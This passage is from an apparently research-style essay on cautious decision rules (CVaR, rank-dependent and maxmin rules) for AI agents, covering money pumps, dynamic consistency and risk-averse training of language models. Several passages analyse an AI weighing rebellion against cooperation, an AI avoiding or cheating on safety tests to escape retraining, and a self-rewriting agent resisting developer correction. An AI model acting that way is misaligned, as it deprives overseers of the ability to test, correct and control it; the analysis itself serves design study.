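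An improvement adds nothing if the agent's chance of getting it is 95% or less. In the ten-outcome gamble at the 20% level, r(0.9) is 0.5, so the step from −$900 to −$100 adds $400, bringing the total to −$500. All later steps add zero, so the agent would not give up anything to raise the top prize from $900 to $9 million.

CVaR is also a maxmin rule. A gamble's CVaR is its lowest average payoff across all distributions that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. At the 20% level the factor is 5, so each 10% outcome can rise to at most 50%. The least favourable distribution puts 50% on −$900 and 50% on −$100, which again averages −$500. The two calculations agree for any gamble, because the lowest average comes from raising the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the worst fraction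 α of the original distribution.

At the 5% level, the distributions in the set can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely as the original distribution does. CVaR therefore gives a designer a simple way to decide how wide a maxmin agent's set should be. But a disaster with zero probability in the original distribution also has zero probability in every distribution in the set.

### The test cases at the 5% level

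A CVaR agent with linear utility values the everyday bet at −$100, because every outcome in the worst 5% is a $100 loss. It would give the same answer if the prize were a trillion dollars. It refuses any gamble with at least a 5% chance of a loss, even a loss of one cent. Below 5%, the gain it requires falls quickly as the chance of loss falls. It accepts a 4% chance of losing $100 for a 96% chance of gaining more than $400, and if the chance of the loss is 1%, a gain of just over $25 is enough.

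Background risk reduces this caution, as it does for other rank-dependent rules. If the agent's wealth is equally likely to end up anywhere in a $10,000 range, the everyday bet is worth about −$6. The agent accepts the bet once the range exceeds about $22,000, roughly ten times the range at which the agent with r(p) = p² accepts it.

In the long-shot case, cooperation and rebellion both leave the agent with nothing in the worst 5% of cases, so both score zero. The rule therefore gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other, however large the payment for cooperating.

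Small changes to the case break the tie. If the AI has $1 in savings that it would lose in a failed rebellion, it cooperates even for no pay. If it is instead 99% sure of being paid for cooperating, one cent is enough to make it cooperate. However, an AI that is 96% sure of winning scores rebellion at 20% of the prize minus 80% of whatever it stands to lose, so a large enough prize will persuade it to rebel. Under CVaR, small penalties strongly deter rebellion, but only while the AI's chance of success is 95% or less.

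When there is a one-in-a-million chance of a loss L, CVaR weights the loss at 20 times its probability. An agent using CVaR will risk losing just under $500,000 to gain $10, a twentieth of what a risk-neutral agent would risk. The CVaR agent treats a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths as equivalent to 160,000 certain deaths. The loss has no effect on VaR, and would have none even if its probability were 4.9%.

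### Mixing in the average

The tie in the long shot and the refusal of every coin flip both arise because CVaR ignores the good outcomes. An obvious remedy is to score options by a mixture:

(1 − λ) × average payoff + λ × CVaR

The agent accepts the everyday bet if 5 × (1 − λ) exceeds 100λ, which requires λ to be below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| Rule | Value of everyday bet | Payment needed in the long shot | Weight of a one-in-a-million disaster |
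|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $5 | 98% of W | 1 in a million |
| VaR, 5% level | −$100 | always a tie | 0 |
| CVaR, 5% level | −$100 | always a tie | 20 in a million |
| 50% average, 50% CVaR at 5% | −$47.50 | 98% of W | 10.5 in a million |
| 96% average, 4% CVaR at 5% | $0.80 | 98% of W | 1.8 in a million |
| 96% average, 4% CVaR at 0.1% | $0.80 | 98% of W | 41 in a million |

Mixing doesn't help with the long shot, because the average breaks the tie and the agent again wants 98% of the prize. But the last rule in the table does fairly well on the other two cases. It accepts the everyday bet and still weights an unlikely disaster at 41 times its probability.

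Its weakness is homogeneity, meaning that the amount the agent would pay to avoid a risk scales in proportion to the possible loss. The agent would pay $41 million to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, which may be prudent, but it would also pay 41 cents to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10, when the average loss is only one cent.

### Limiting the probability of disaster

A designer could instead let the agent maximise its average payoff among the options whose probability of disaster is below a fixed limit. This is less restrictive than ranking the avoidance of catastrophe above everything else, because the agent can ignore differences in risk below the limit. It accepts the everyday bet at its full value of $5. In the long shot it still wants 98% of the prize, unless the designer counts a rebellion as a disaster.

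If the limit on the probability of disaster is one in a million, the agent would accept a risk of 0.9 in a million for a dollar but refuse a risk of 1.1 in a million for any sum. The limit also treats disasters of all sizes alike. Because small risks accumulate, it has to cover the agent's whole career. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions, each action could carry a risk of only about one in 100 million. If every option exceeds the limit, the agent needs another rule, such as choosing the least dangerous option.

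Some methods for training language models use similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on harm, and tests whether the trained system stays within the real limit with high confidence. The experiments used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

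Many such limits apply only to average harm, so many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with stochastic dominance, which requires that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. A weighted version of this condition controls a family of tail measures at once. But if the reference model is unsafe, the new model can meet the condition and still be unsafe.

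### Learning from the worst runs

A reinforcement learning agent uses the rewards it receives to adjust its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The standard way to maximise CVaR is to sample a batch of runs, find the cut-off q for the worst fraction α, and discard every run above it. Each remaining run gets a weight of R − q, where R is its total reward. This weight is negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it did in those runs.

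Learning only from the worst runs wastes most of the data. With 400 runs and a level of 5%, the agent learns from 20 of them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identified a worse problem, called "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, a short path to the goal crosses a zone that has a guard 20% of the time, and the agent loses 32 points on average when the guard is there. A longer path avoids the zone and has the better CVaR. During standard training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its runs, but those runs were never among the worst 5%, so it never learned that the path was good.

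In most batches, all of the worst runs wandered without reaching the guard or the goal and scored exactly −32, so every R − q was zero and learning stopped. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to escape. If 25% of runs share the lowest score, an agent that trains on the worst 5% of 400 runs has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping within a million steps.

One training method starts with all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones, while sampling dangerous conditions more often. In a driving simulation, it reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by 28%. It works only if trainers can control how often dangerous conditions occur.

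More recent methods avoid discarding runs. They draw on a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which finds VaR and CVaR together:

CVaR_α(X) = max over y of { y − (1/α) × E[max(y − X, 0)] }

The best y is VaR. In the ten-outcome gamble at the 20% level, setting y to −100 gives −100 − 5 × (0.1 × 800) = −500. For a fixed y, a policy that maximises the expression in braces also maximises the average of min(X, y). An agent can therefore learn from every run if it counts any reward above y as y.

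Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, build on this idea and prove that it gives the right policy if the cap equals the VaR of the best policy. In practice, they have to estimate the cap during training. In a version of the guarded maze, their agent found the safe path in all six training runs, compared with two of six for a stronger form of the standard method and none for the original form. However, when the minimum cap was too high, their agent settled on the short path.

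Luo and Delage instead use the fact that CVaR is an average of VaRs. An agent can improve its VaR step by step with data from all its runs, so they add updates that do this to the standard method's updates. They tested the combination with only 20 runs per update, which at a 10% level leaves the standard method two runs to learn from. In their maze, their method reliably found the safe path, return capping sometimes missed it, and the standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. In a moon-landing game where landing on the right earned a highly variable bonus, only their agent came close to always landing on the left. They have not proved that the added updates always lead to the best policy.

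### Tail training for language models

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied CVaR to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The training schedule, much like Greenberg and colleagues', began with all the prompts and then concentrated on those that led to the most toxic or negative text.

A model trained this way has a fixed level of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose caution users can adjust. Their main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters, and a separate model scored its answers for safety. On the worst 20% of answers, the average score rose from −2.83 before training to 8.54. A model trained only for the 20% level scored 8.58, and one trained for the 90% level scored 5.57. The untrained model scored 0.98 when told to be cautious.

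Caution reduced performance only slightly on this task but more on another, writing positive film reviews. A model trained on its worst 10% of answers scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, against 0.89 for a model trained on its worst 90%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose this level. The levels they used are also far higher than the probabilities of catastrophic risks. At the 20% level, a one-in-a-million failure gets a weight of only five in a million.

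*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to improve reasoning. It gives extra weight to low scores so that a model keeps working on difficult maths and coding problems. The usual method learns nothing from a problem if the model gets every attempt wrong, so *RiskPO* scores problems in bundles. The resulting models reasoned better than those trained on average scores, but they were not more cautious in any sense relevant to disasters.

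### Disasters missing from the data

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. At the 5% level, this should lower its CVaR by about $20. If CVaR is estimated from 400 runs, the disaster almost certainly won't occur in any of them, and the estimate will omit it. If it does occur, that run will be among the 20 worst and will lower the estimate by about $50,000. An agent trained on such estimates therefore either ignores the disaster or overreacts to it. Even after a million runs, there is a 37% chance that the disaster has never occurred.

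Statisticians try to fill this gap with extreme value theory, which uses moderately bad losses to predict much worse ones. Troop (2019) used it for bandit problems in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) extended it to policies with few parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) made it practical for neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*.

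Their method picks a threshold u and fits a standard curve to the losses beyond it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which is higher when extreme losses are more common. If losses exceed u s times as often as the level of interest, the average loss in the tail is approximately

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

For example, suppose 5% of losses exceed u, σ is $100, and we want the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, so s is 50. That average is about $1,740 above u if ξ is 0.4, but about $490 above u if ξ is close to zero. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which the agent has to infer from milder losses.

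Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on hedging, in which a network trades to offset losses on a financial contract. The method behaved much like ordinary CVaR training in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones. When the curve doesn't fit the data, the method uses ordinary CVaR instead.

This kind of extrapolation is reasonable when a disaster is a larger version of something common, as a market crash is a larger version of a bad trading day. But an AI system's first attempt to seize power may have no milder version in its training data. Trainers can simulate such an attempt only if they have thought of it.

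*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly extrapolates from tests to deployment. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over many more prompts. The forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Searching directly for harmful prompts avoids that assumption, but it can miss some dangers and find others that are too rare to matter in practice.

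## Inconsistency over time and refusal of information

Agents that weight outcomes by rank, maximise CVaR or plan for the worst of several distributions all score a gamble as a whole. This causes no trouble if the agent chooses only once. But if the gamble resolves in stages, the early stages rule out some outcomes before the agent chooses again. The agent may then rank the remaining options differently than it did in its original plan.

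### Where the reversal comes from

In the staged choice, the game continues only if a first coin lands heads. The agent then chooses between $40 and a second coin flip for $100. Before the first coin lands, the agent can compare planning to take the $40 with planning to take the second flip. Each plan is an even mixture of the planned option and whatever the agent gets on tails.

Under the independence axiom, such a mixture cannot reverse a preference. An agent that satisfies the axiom and prefers $40 to the flip must therefore also prefer the plan that ends in $40. For example, a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 values the flip at $38, so it plans to take the $40 and then takes it.

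An agent that breaks the axiom can plan to take the flip but prefer the $40 when it has to choose. It is then dynamically inconsistent, because it abandons its plan after learning only that the first coin landed heads, which the plan already allowed for.

The argument assumes that the agent judges a plan only by the overall probabilities of its outcomes. It also assumes that, at each later stage, the agent considers only what can still happen, a property economists call consequentialism. Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in its attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three. A similar limit applies to attitudes to risk.

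### Three reversals

Suppose the first coin pays $100 on tails. A rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² values the plan to take the $40 at 40 + ¼ × 60 = $55. The plan to flip offers a 75% chance of $100, which is worth 0.75² × 100 = $56.25, so the agent plans to flip. But if the first coin lands heads, the flip is worth only ¼ × 100 = $25, so the agent takes the $40 instead.

If tails pays nothing, this agent is consistent. It values the plan to take the $40 at $10 and the plan to flip at $6.25, and it takes the $40 as planned. Other weighting functions cause a reversal even then. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), an agent values the plan to flip at $13.40 and the plan to take the $40 at $11.70, but on arrival it values the flip at only $29.30 and takes the $40 instead.

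A CVaR agent at the 5% level is consistent when the first stage is a fair coin that pays $100 on tails, because it values the plan to take the $40 at $40 and the plan to flip at $0. Its preference can reverse when the choice is unlikely to arise. Suppose the game has a 4% chance of continuing and otherwise pays $100. If the agent plans to take the $40, its worst 5% of cases are a 4% chance of $40 and a 1% chance of $100, which average $52. If it plans to flip, they are a 2% chance of $0 and a 3% chance of $100, which average $60, so it plans to flip. Once the game continues, the flip has a 50% chance of paying nothing. The flip's CVaR is then $0, so the agent takes the $40.

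For the maxmin agent, we can replace the coins with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $100. If not, the agent is told so and bets on red or black, winning $100 if it is right. Before the draw, the plan to bet on black has a known 2/3 probability of winning, so the agent values it at $66.67. The plan to bet on red has a probability that could be as low as 1/3, so the agent values it at $33.33.

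After the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, it updates every distribution. If the urn holds no black balls, the ball must be red. If it holds 60, the chance of red is 1/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is therefore worth $33.33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so the agent bets on red. Bastianello and colleagues describe the same reversal in a group of climate experts who choose the policy with the best worst case.

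A little ambiguity can cause such reversals. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) describes a game in which a player is almost sure of an opponent's move. If the player's doubt exceeds 1 in 102, the player plans to choose one action with certainty, but on reaching the decision wants to choose it with a probability of only 1 in 102.

### Turning a reversal into a sure loss

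A trader can use these reversals to build a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose the rank-dependent agent holds a ticket that pays $40 if the first coin lands heads and $100 if it lands tails. The trader charges $1 to swap it for a ticket that still pays $100 on tails but gives the agent the second flip on heads. The agent accepts because it values the new ticket at $55.25 after the fee and the old one at $55.

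If the first coin lands tails, the agent ends up with $99 instead of $100. If it lands heads, the agent now holds a flip that it values at $25, so it will pay the trader another $10 to swap the flip for $40. It ends up with $29, although it would have had $40 if it had refused both trades.

The other agents are vulnerable to the same scheme, and they would pay more.

| Agent | Most it will pay for the first swap | Most it will pay to swap back |
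|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | $1.25 | $15 |
| CVaR, 5% level | $8 | $40 |
| Maxmin, any mix of black and yellow possible | $33.33 | $33.33 |

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The trader's scheme works on a naive agent, one that chooses the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. Naive choice is practical because the agent doesn't need to predict its own behaviour. A program that rescores its options at every step is naive unless someone designs it otherwise. But even Siniscalchi, who defends ambiguity aversion, regards naive choice as irrational because it can lead to a result that is worse in every case.

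A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do at each later stage and treats those choices as fixed. It then picks what the economist Robert Strotz called "the best plan among those [s]he will actually follow". The rank-dependent agent predicts that it will take the $40 on heads, so it won't pay $1 for a flip that it would only swap back.

The case for sophistication is that a sophisticated agent treats its later preferences as facts about its situation. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) applies similar reasoning to research. Before looking for more evidence, an agent should consider what it would do after each possible finding, and this can give it a good reason not to look.

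A sophisticated agent can also lose money unnecessarily. It values the game at $55, because it knows it won't flip. If someone removed the $40 option, it would have to flip and would value the game at $56.25, so it will pay up to $1.25 to have that option removed. If it pays $1, it ends up with $1 less than if it had stuck to the plan to flip without paying, however the coins land.

A resolute agent avoids this payment by carrying out its original plan. On heads, the agent flips, even though it would take the $40 if it faced the same choice with no history. There are two main arguments for acting this way.

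In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather flip a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. After the coin lands, the loser points out that she still prefers a flip to giving the treat away, and asks for another. She can reasonably refuse, because the loser has already had a fair chance. In Machina's view, an agent that cares about whole gambles should likewise count the risks it has already borne, so evaluating its later choices without them misrepresents what it cares about.

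In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen makes the more practical argument that an agent that can rely on itself to follow a plan does better, by the standards it started with, than one that has to spend resources to restrict its own choices. McClennen's agent resolves to follow a plan and treats that resolution as a reason to act. Machina's agent doesn't need such a resolution, because its preferences at the second stage already agree with its plan.

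In both versions, the agent's choice depends on things that can no longer happen. The first coin has landed heads in both cases, but the rank-dependent agent takes the flip if tails would have paid $100 and takes the $40 if tails would have paid nothing. To choose this way, a machine would need an accurate record of its original plan and of everything it considered when making that plan. It would also have to know how far back to go, since a plan made at the start of one task may be part of a longer gamble.

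Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. On this view, rationality applies to each action separately, so an agent may be rational at every step and still end up with less money.

### Why an agent might rewrite itself

A sophisticated agent that can edit its own code may not need to pay anyone to remove its options. Before the first coin lands, the rank-dependent agent can add an instruction to flip on heads, which raises the game's value from $55 to $56.25. The CVaR agent gains $8 in the same way, and the maxmin agent gains $33.33. A capable agent that expects many staged choices therefore has a reason to make itself resolute.

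After this change, the agent would still rank whole plans by its cautious rule, so it wouldn't be an expected utility maximiser. It would only stop reconsidering its plans halfway through. But this might surprise developers who had tested it on single choices. In those tests, the CVaR agent would have refused every coin flip that could leave it with nothing when $40 was available. After the change, it would take such a flip in the unlikely branch where its plan called for one.

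The outcome also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. It commits to the flip if it does so before the first coin lands, and to the $40 if it does so afterwards. An agent edits its rule to serve the preferences it has at the time, which may not be the ones its designers intended to last. Unless its plan allows for correction, it may also have a reason to resist developers who want to change the rule later.

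### Why free information can't hurt an expected utility maximiser

Good's theorem concerns an agent that can look at some evidence, at no cost, before choosing an option. Let s stand for a possible finding, P(s) for its probability, and E[u(a) | s] for the expected utility of option a after that finding. Without looking, the agent has to choose one option for all findings, so the best it can achieve is

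max over a of { Σ P(s) × E[u(a) | s] }

If it looks first, it can choose the best option for each finding:

Σ P(s) × { max over a of E[u(a) | s] }

The second quantity can't be lower, because the agent could always ignore the finding and choose the same option. It is higher if some possible finding would lead the agent to a better choice. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly, and that looking doesn't change anything else in the world.

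In the staged choice, someone may offer to reveal the second coin after the first has landed heads. A risk-neutral agent would then take $100 if the second coin shows heads and $40 if it shows tails, for an average of $70, compared with $50 for flipping blind. The rank-dependent agent also welcomes the offer, which raises the value of its position from $40 to $55. The information can't leave it with less than the $40 it would otherwise have taken.

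### When a cautious agent pays not to know

The rank-dependent agent has the opposite attitude to the first coin. Suppose that tails pays $100 and that the coin has landed but is still covered. If the agent has to choose now what to do on heads, it chooses the flip and values its position at $56.25. If it looks first, it will take the $40 on heads, so its position is worth $55, and it will therefore pay up to $1.25 not to look.

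A cautious agent may also refuse information that would be useful to a risk-neutral agent. Suppose it can take a safe $40 or start a project that pays $100 or nothing. A free test has a 10% chance of an encouraging result, after which the project has an 80% chance of success. After a discouraging result, the project is certain to fail. For a risk-neutral agent, the test raises the average payoff from $40 to $44.

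After an encouraging result, the rank-dependent agent would value the project at 0.8² × 100 = $64 and would start it. Beforehand, it sees that taking the test gives it an 8% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $40 and a 2% chance of nothing. It values this gamble at

0.98² × 40 + 0.08² × 60 = $38.80

The agent will therefore pay up to $1.20 to avoid a free test, because the 2% chance that an encouraging result will mislead it matters more to it than the 8% chance of a real gain. Buchak argues that agents may rationally avoid evidence in situations like this, where the potential gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* extends the point from practical decisions to beliefs. It argues that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be good even from the standpoint of accuracy.

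Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that aversion to information is typical of theories other than expected utility. This aversion can be severe for a maxmin agent that updates every distribution. Suppose such an agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin landed heads, and values the ticket at $50. Someone also draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in completely unknown proportions, and offers to tell the agent whether the two results "match" (heads with red, or tails with black).

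If they match, the chance of heads equals the urn's share of red balls, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, it equals the share of black balls, which is just as uncertain. Either answer reduces the ticket's worst-case value to zero. A trader could sell the agent this ticket for $49, tell it the answer and buy the ticket back for $1, leaving the agent with a sure loss of $48. If the agent foresees this, it will pay almost $50 to avoid hearing an answer that is useless to it.

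### What this means for testing AI systems

Developers want AI systems to check their plans, for example by running a simulation or asking for a second opinion. A sophisticated rank-dependent agent might skip a simulation because an encouraging result would lead it to start a project it would now rather avoid. Its developers could make the check compulsory, or let the agent decide in advance how it will respond to each result. If the agent could bind itself to take the $40 whatever the test showed, it would have no reason to pay to avoid the test, but it would also gain nothing from it.

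Good's theorem covers what an agent learns, not what other people learn about the agent, so it does not guarantee that an expected utility maximiser will cooperate with safety tests. If an AI has goals that its developers would want to change, a test may lead them to retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid or cheat on the test, even if its preferences are coherent. The CARA agents that Forethought recommends would welcome free information for their own use, but they would still need another incentive to reveal what they want.

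### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that consequences like these should make us stop treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They count a choice as rational if an analysis of it wouldn't embarrass the person who made it. Ellsberg's choices look reasonable in isolation, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a person should be embarrassed by the consequences.

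*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft, gives an example about sunk costs, which are costs the agent can't recover. The example uses Ellsberg's urn. A maxmin agent can pay a fee to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent bets on red or black to win $100. With a fee of $30, the best plan is to pay and then bet on black, which is worth $66.67 − $30 = $36.67. If the fee is above $33.33, the best plan is to refuse and bet on red, which is worth $33.33.

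An agent that sticks to its plans bets on black if it paid the fee and on red if it didn't, once it knows that the ball isn't yellow. It does so although the fee can't be recovered and the urn is the same in both cases. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed an updating rule that produces this behaviour. Under this rule, when the fee is $30, the agent discards every distribution in which fewer than 15 balls are black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent has learned nothing about the number of black balls, and discards these distributions only because they would make it abandon its plan.

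Siniscalchi replies that a theory that gives up consequentialism is supposed to let past choices affect later ones, so the complaint only expresses a preference for a different theory. He also argues that critics mistake the agent's desire for commitment for a dislike of information. An agent that declines to look at evidence keeps the ability to carry out its plan. If it could commit itself to any plan, including one that ignored the evidence, free evidence would never make it worse off.

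Siniscalchi compares such an agent to a smoker who throws away cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected this comparison, because a smoker can't reason away a craving, but a person who dislikes the results of a decision rule can adopt another. Siniscalchi answers that people should reconsider their preferences first, but that some may still hold them afterwards, and theorists then have no authority to overrule them.

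He does share some of the critics' doubts about giving up consequentialism. In his example, an agent learns that a ball isn't yellow and must bet on one of the other colours. The agent regards the remaining odds as ambiguous if yellow would have paid nothing, but acts as if it knew them exactly if yellow would have paid $1, even though it has received the same information in both cases.

Siniscalchi's reply convincingly defends people who have these preferences. It is less useful to a designer, who can decide whether to give a machine such preferences in the first place. If an agent will give up resources to avoid learning an irrelevant fact, that is a practical drawback, whether or not the agent would stand by that choice on reflection.

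Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they have learned to avoid unknown odds, in case someone is manipulating the odds, and misapply this habit in a laboratory. An AI system that deals with strangers will often face odds that someone really can manipulate, so the habit might be worth the inconsistency over time and refusal of information there. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with their critique but recommends choices that hold up well across many probability estimates, and accepts that such choices will depend on context.

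### How much does exploitability prove?

Some writers on AI have used money pumps to argue that highly capable systems will act as expected utility maximisers. They claim that other agents can exploit any system that doesn't maximise expected utility, and that highly capable systems will avoid being exploited. If they are right, a designer who builds a rank-dependent or maxmin agent can't expect its caution to survive as it becomes more capable.

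In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects each step. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. An agent that puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else will pay a penny to remove even the smallest risk of one, which may be wasteful but isn't a sure loss.

Bales also doubts that every weakness is worth removing. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it and can exploit it. Obeying the axioms doesn't protect against threats or fraud, and it takes computing power that a system could use for other things. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in competitive markets. An AI with cyclic preferences might not want its successor to be consistent, since the successor might pay for swaps that the original AI considers harmful.

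Learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't by itself tell us what it will do, because any behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that gives positive value to exactly the actions the agent takes. Bales still thinks exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in the situations they meet most often.

Thornley made a different objection in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't show that an agent violating the axioms will accept sure losses. Showing this requires a further argument about how such agents make a series of choices, and Thornley thinks that argument fails for the completeness axiom. An agent that can't compare some of its options can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the money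 pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) supplies the missing arguments, with compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and an argument for continuity that is almost a money pump. They are meant to work even against agents with foresight. The sophisticated agent that pays $1 to lose its $40 option shows how this is possible when an agent violates independence. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump against cyclic preferences that doesn't require the agent to trust its own future rationality after it has acted irrationally.

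The disagreement about cautious agents depends mostly on whether resolute choice is rational. Gustafsson rejects it on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. Thornley's agent breaks this principle by remembering what it turned down, and so does a rank-dependent agent that keeps to its plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online critique, similarly points out that an agent could avoid the standard pump by looking at the whole series of trades.

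Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a designer can still build a machine that stores a plan and follows it, so exploitability doesn't prove that a cautious agent must maximise expected utility. It does show that an agent that violates independence must either take its past into account or sometimes pay for something it could have had for free.

How much an agent can lose depends on its decision rule and on who is looking for weaknesses. In the examples above, a sophisticated rank-dependent agent would pay at most $1.25 to bind itself, while a maxmin agent would pay more than $33. Bales points out that exploiters need to know an agent's preferences, but this protects an AI system less than it protects a person. Anyone with access to a widely used model can offer it thousands of trial bets, and a scheme that works on one copy will probably work on all the others.

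## Cautious rules that stay consistent over time

An agent whose preferences never reverse does not need to record its plans or bind itself to them. Expected utility maximisers are agents of this kind. Researchers have looked for other cautious rules that prevent reversals, partly for coherence and partly because rules that allow them are very hard to compute with.

### Backward induction

The usual way to solve a problem with many stages is to start at the end. The agent finds the best choice at each possible final decision, then uses the values of those choices as the payoffs for the decisions one stage earlier. It repeats this until it reaches the present. Economists call the method backward induction, and computer scientists call it dynamic programming.

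Backward induction takes far less computation than comparing complete plans. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions and sees a coin flip after each one. A complete plan must specify an action after every possible sequence of flips, so there are about 10^308 plans to compare. Backward induction needs only about 350,000 comparisons.

The method works only if the agent can replace a later stage with its value without changing the value of the whole gamble. A rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² can't do this. In the staged choice with $100 on tails, it values the plan to flip at $56.25, but if it first replaces the second flip with its value of $25, it values the same plan at $43.75.

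A sophisticated agent also reasons backward from the end, but only to predict its own later choices. It still scores each plan as a whole.

### Rectangular sets

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) make the maxmin agent consistent by requiring its set of distributions to be rectangular. A distribution over a two-stage gamble consists of probabilities for the first stage and, for each first-stage result, probabilities for the second. A set is rectangular if combining first-stage probabilities from one member with second-stage probabilities from others always produces a distribution in the set.

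The agent can then find the worst case in stages, starting with the least favourable second-stage probabilities after each first-stage result and then finding the least favourable first-stage probabilities. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that follows the maxmin rule at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

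Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows what this involves. Someone draws a ball and will announce whether it is yellow. The chance that it isn't yellow could be anything from 1/3 to 1. If it isn't, the chance that it is red could also be anything from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, these two numbers are linked because the urn holds exactly 30 red balls. A rectangular set has to include every combination, even those the agent knows are impossible. For example, if both numbers are 1/3, the chance of red is 1/9, as if the urn held 10 red balls, and if both are 1, every ball is red.

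| Bet that pays $100 | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |
| Red | $33.33 | $11.11 |

In the staged version, the agent with the original set planned to bet on black and then switched to red. With the rectangular set, it plans to bet on red from the start, so a trader has no reversal to exploit.

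But the agent now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", the opposite of the choice that motivated ambiguity aversion. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and conclude that consistency is problematic in some ambiguous settings. Bastianello and colleagues point out that the agent even prefers a bet on red, which has a known 1/3 chance of winning, to a bet on "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance.

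They regard this as a reasonable response to the ambiguity that the announcement will create. However, an agent that has already placed its bet cannot use the announcement. If someone were instead going to announce whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the agent would value "black or yellow" at $66.67. It is hard to see why a designer would want an agent whose valuation of a simple bet depends on which announcement will be made.

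The repair is more natural when beliefs are specified one step at a time. Suppose a price rises each day with a probability between 45% and 55%, and nothing links one day's probability to the next. The set is then rectangular from the start, and the agent doesn't have to consider anything it knows to be false. Epstein and Schneider think most models in economics and finance are like this.

*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a similar condition for the smooth rule. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) instead change how the agent updates its beliefs so that it can use backward induction. But their agents may care about when they learn something.

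### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers need rectangularity for a different reason. They often describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent applies the maxmin rule to a long task by looking for the policy with the best worst case.

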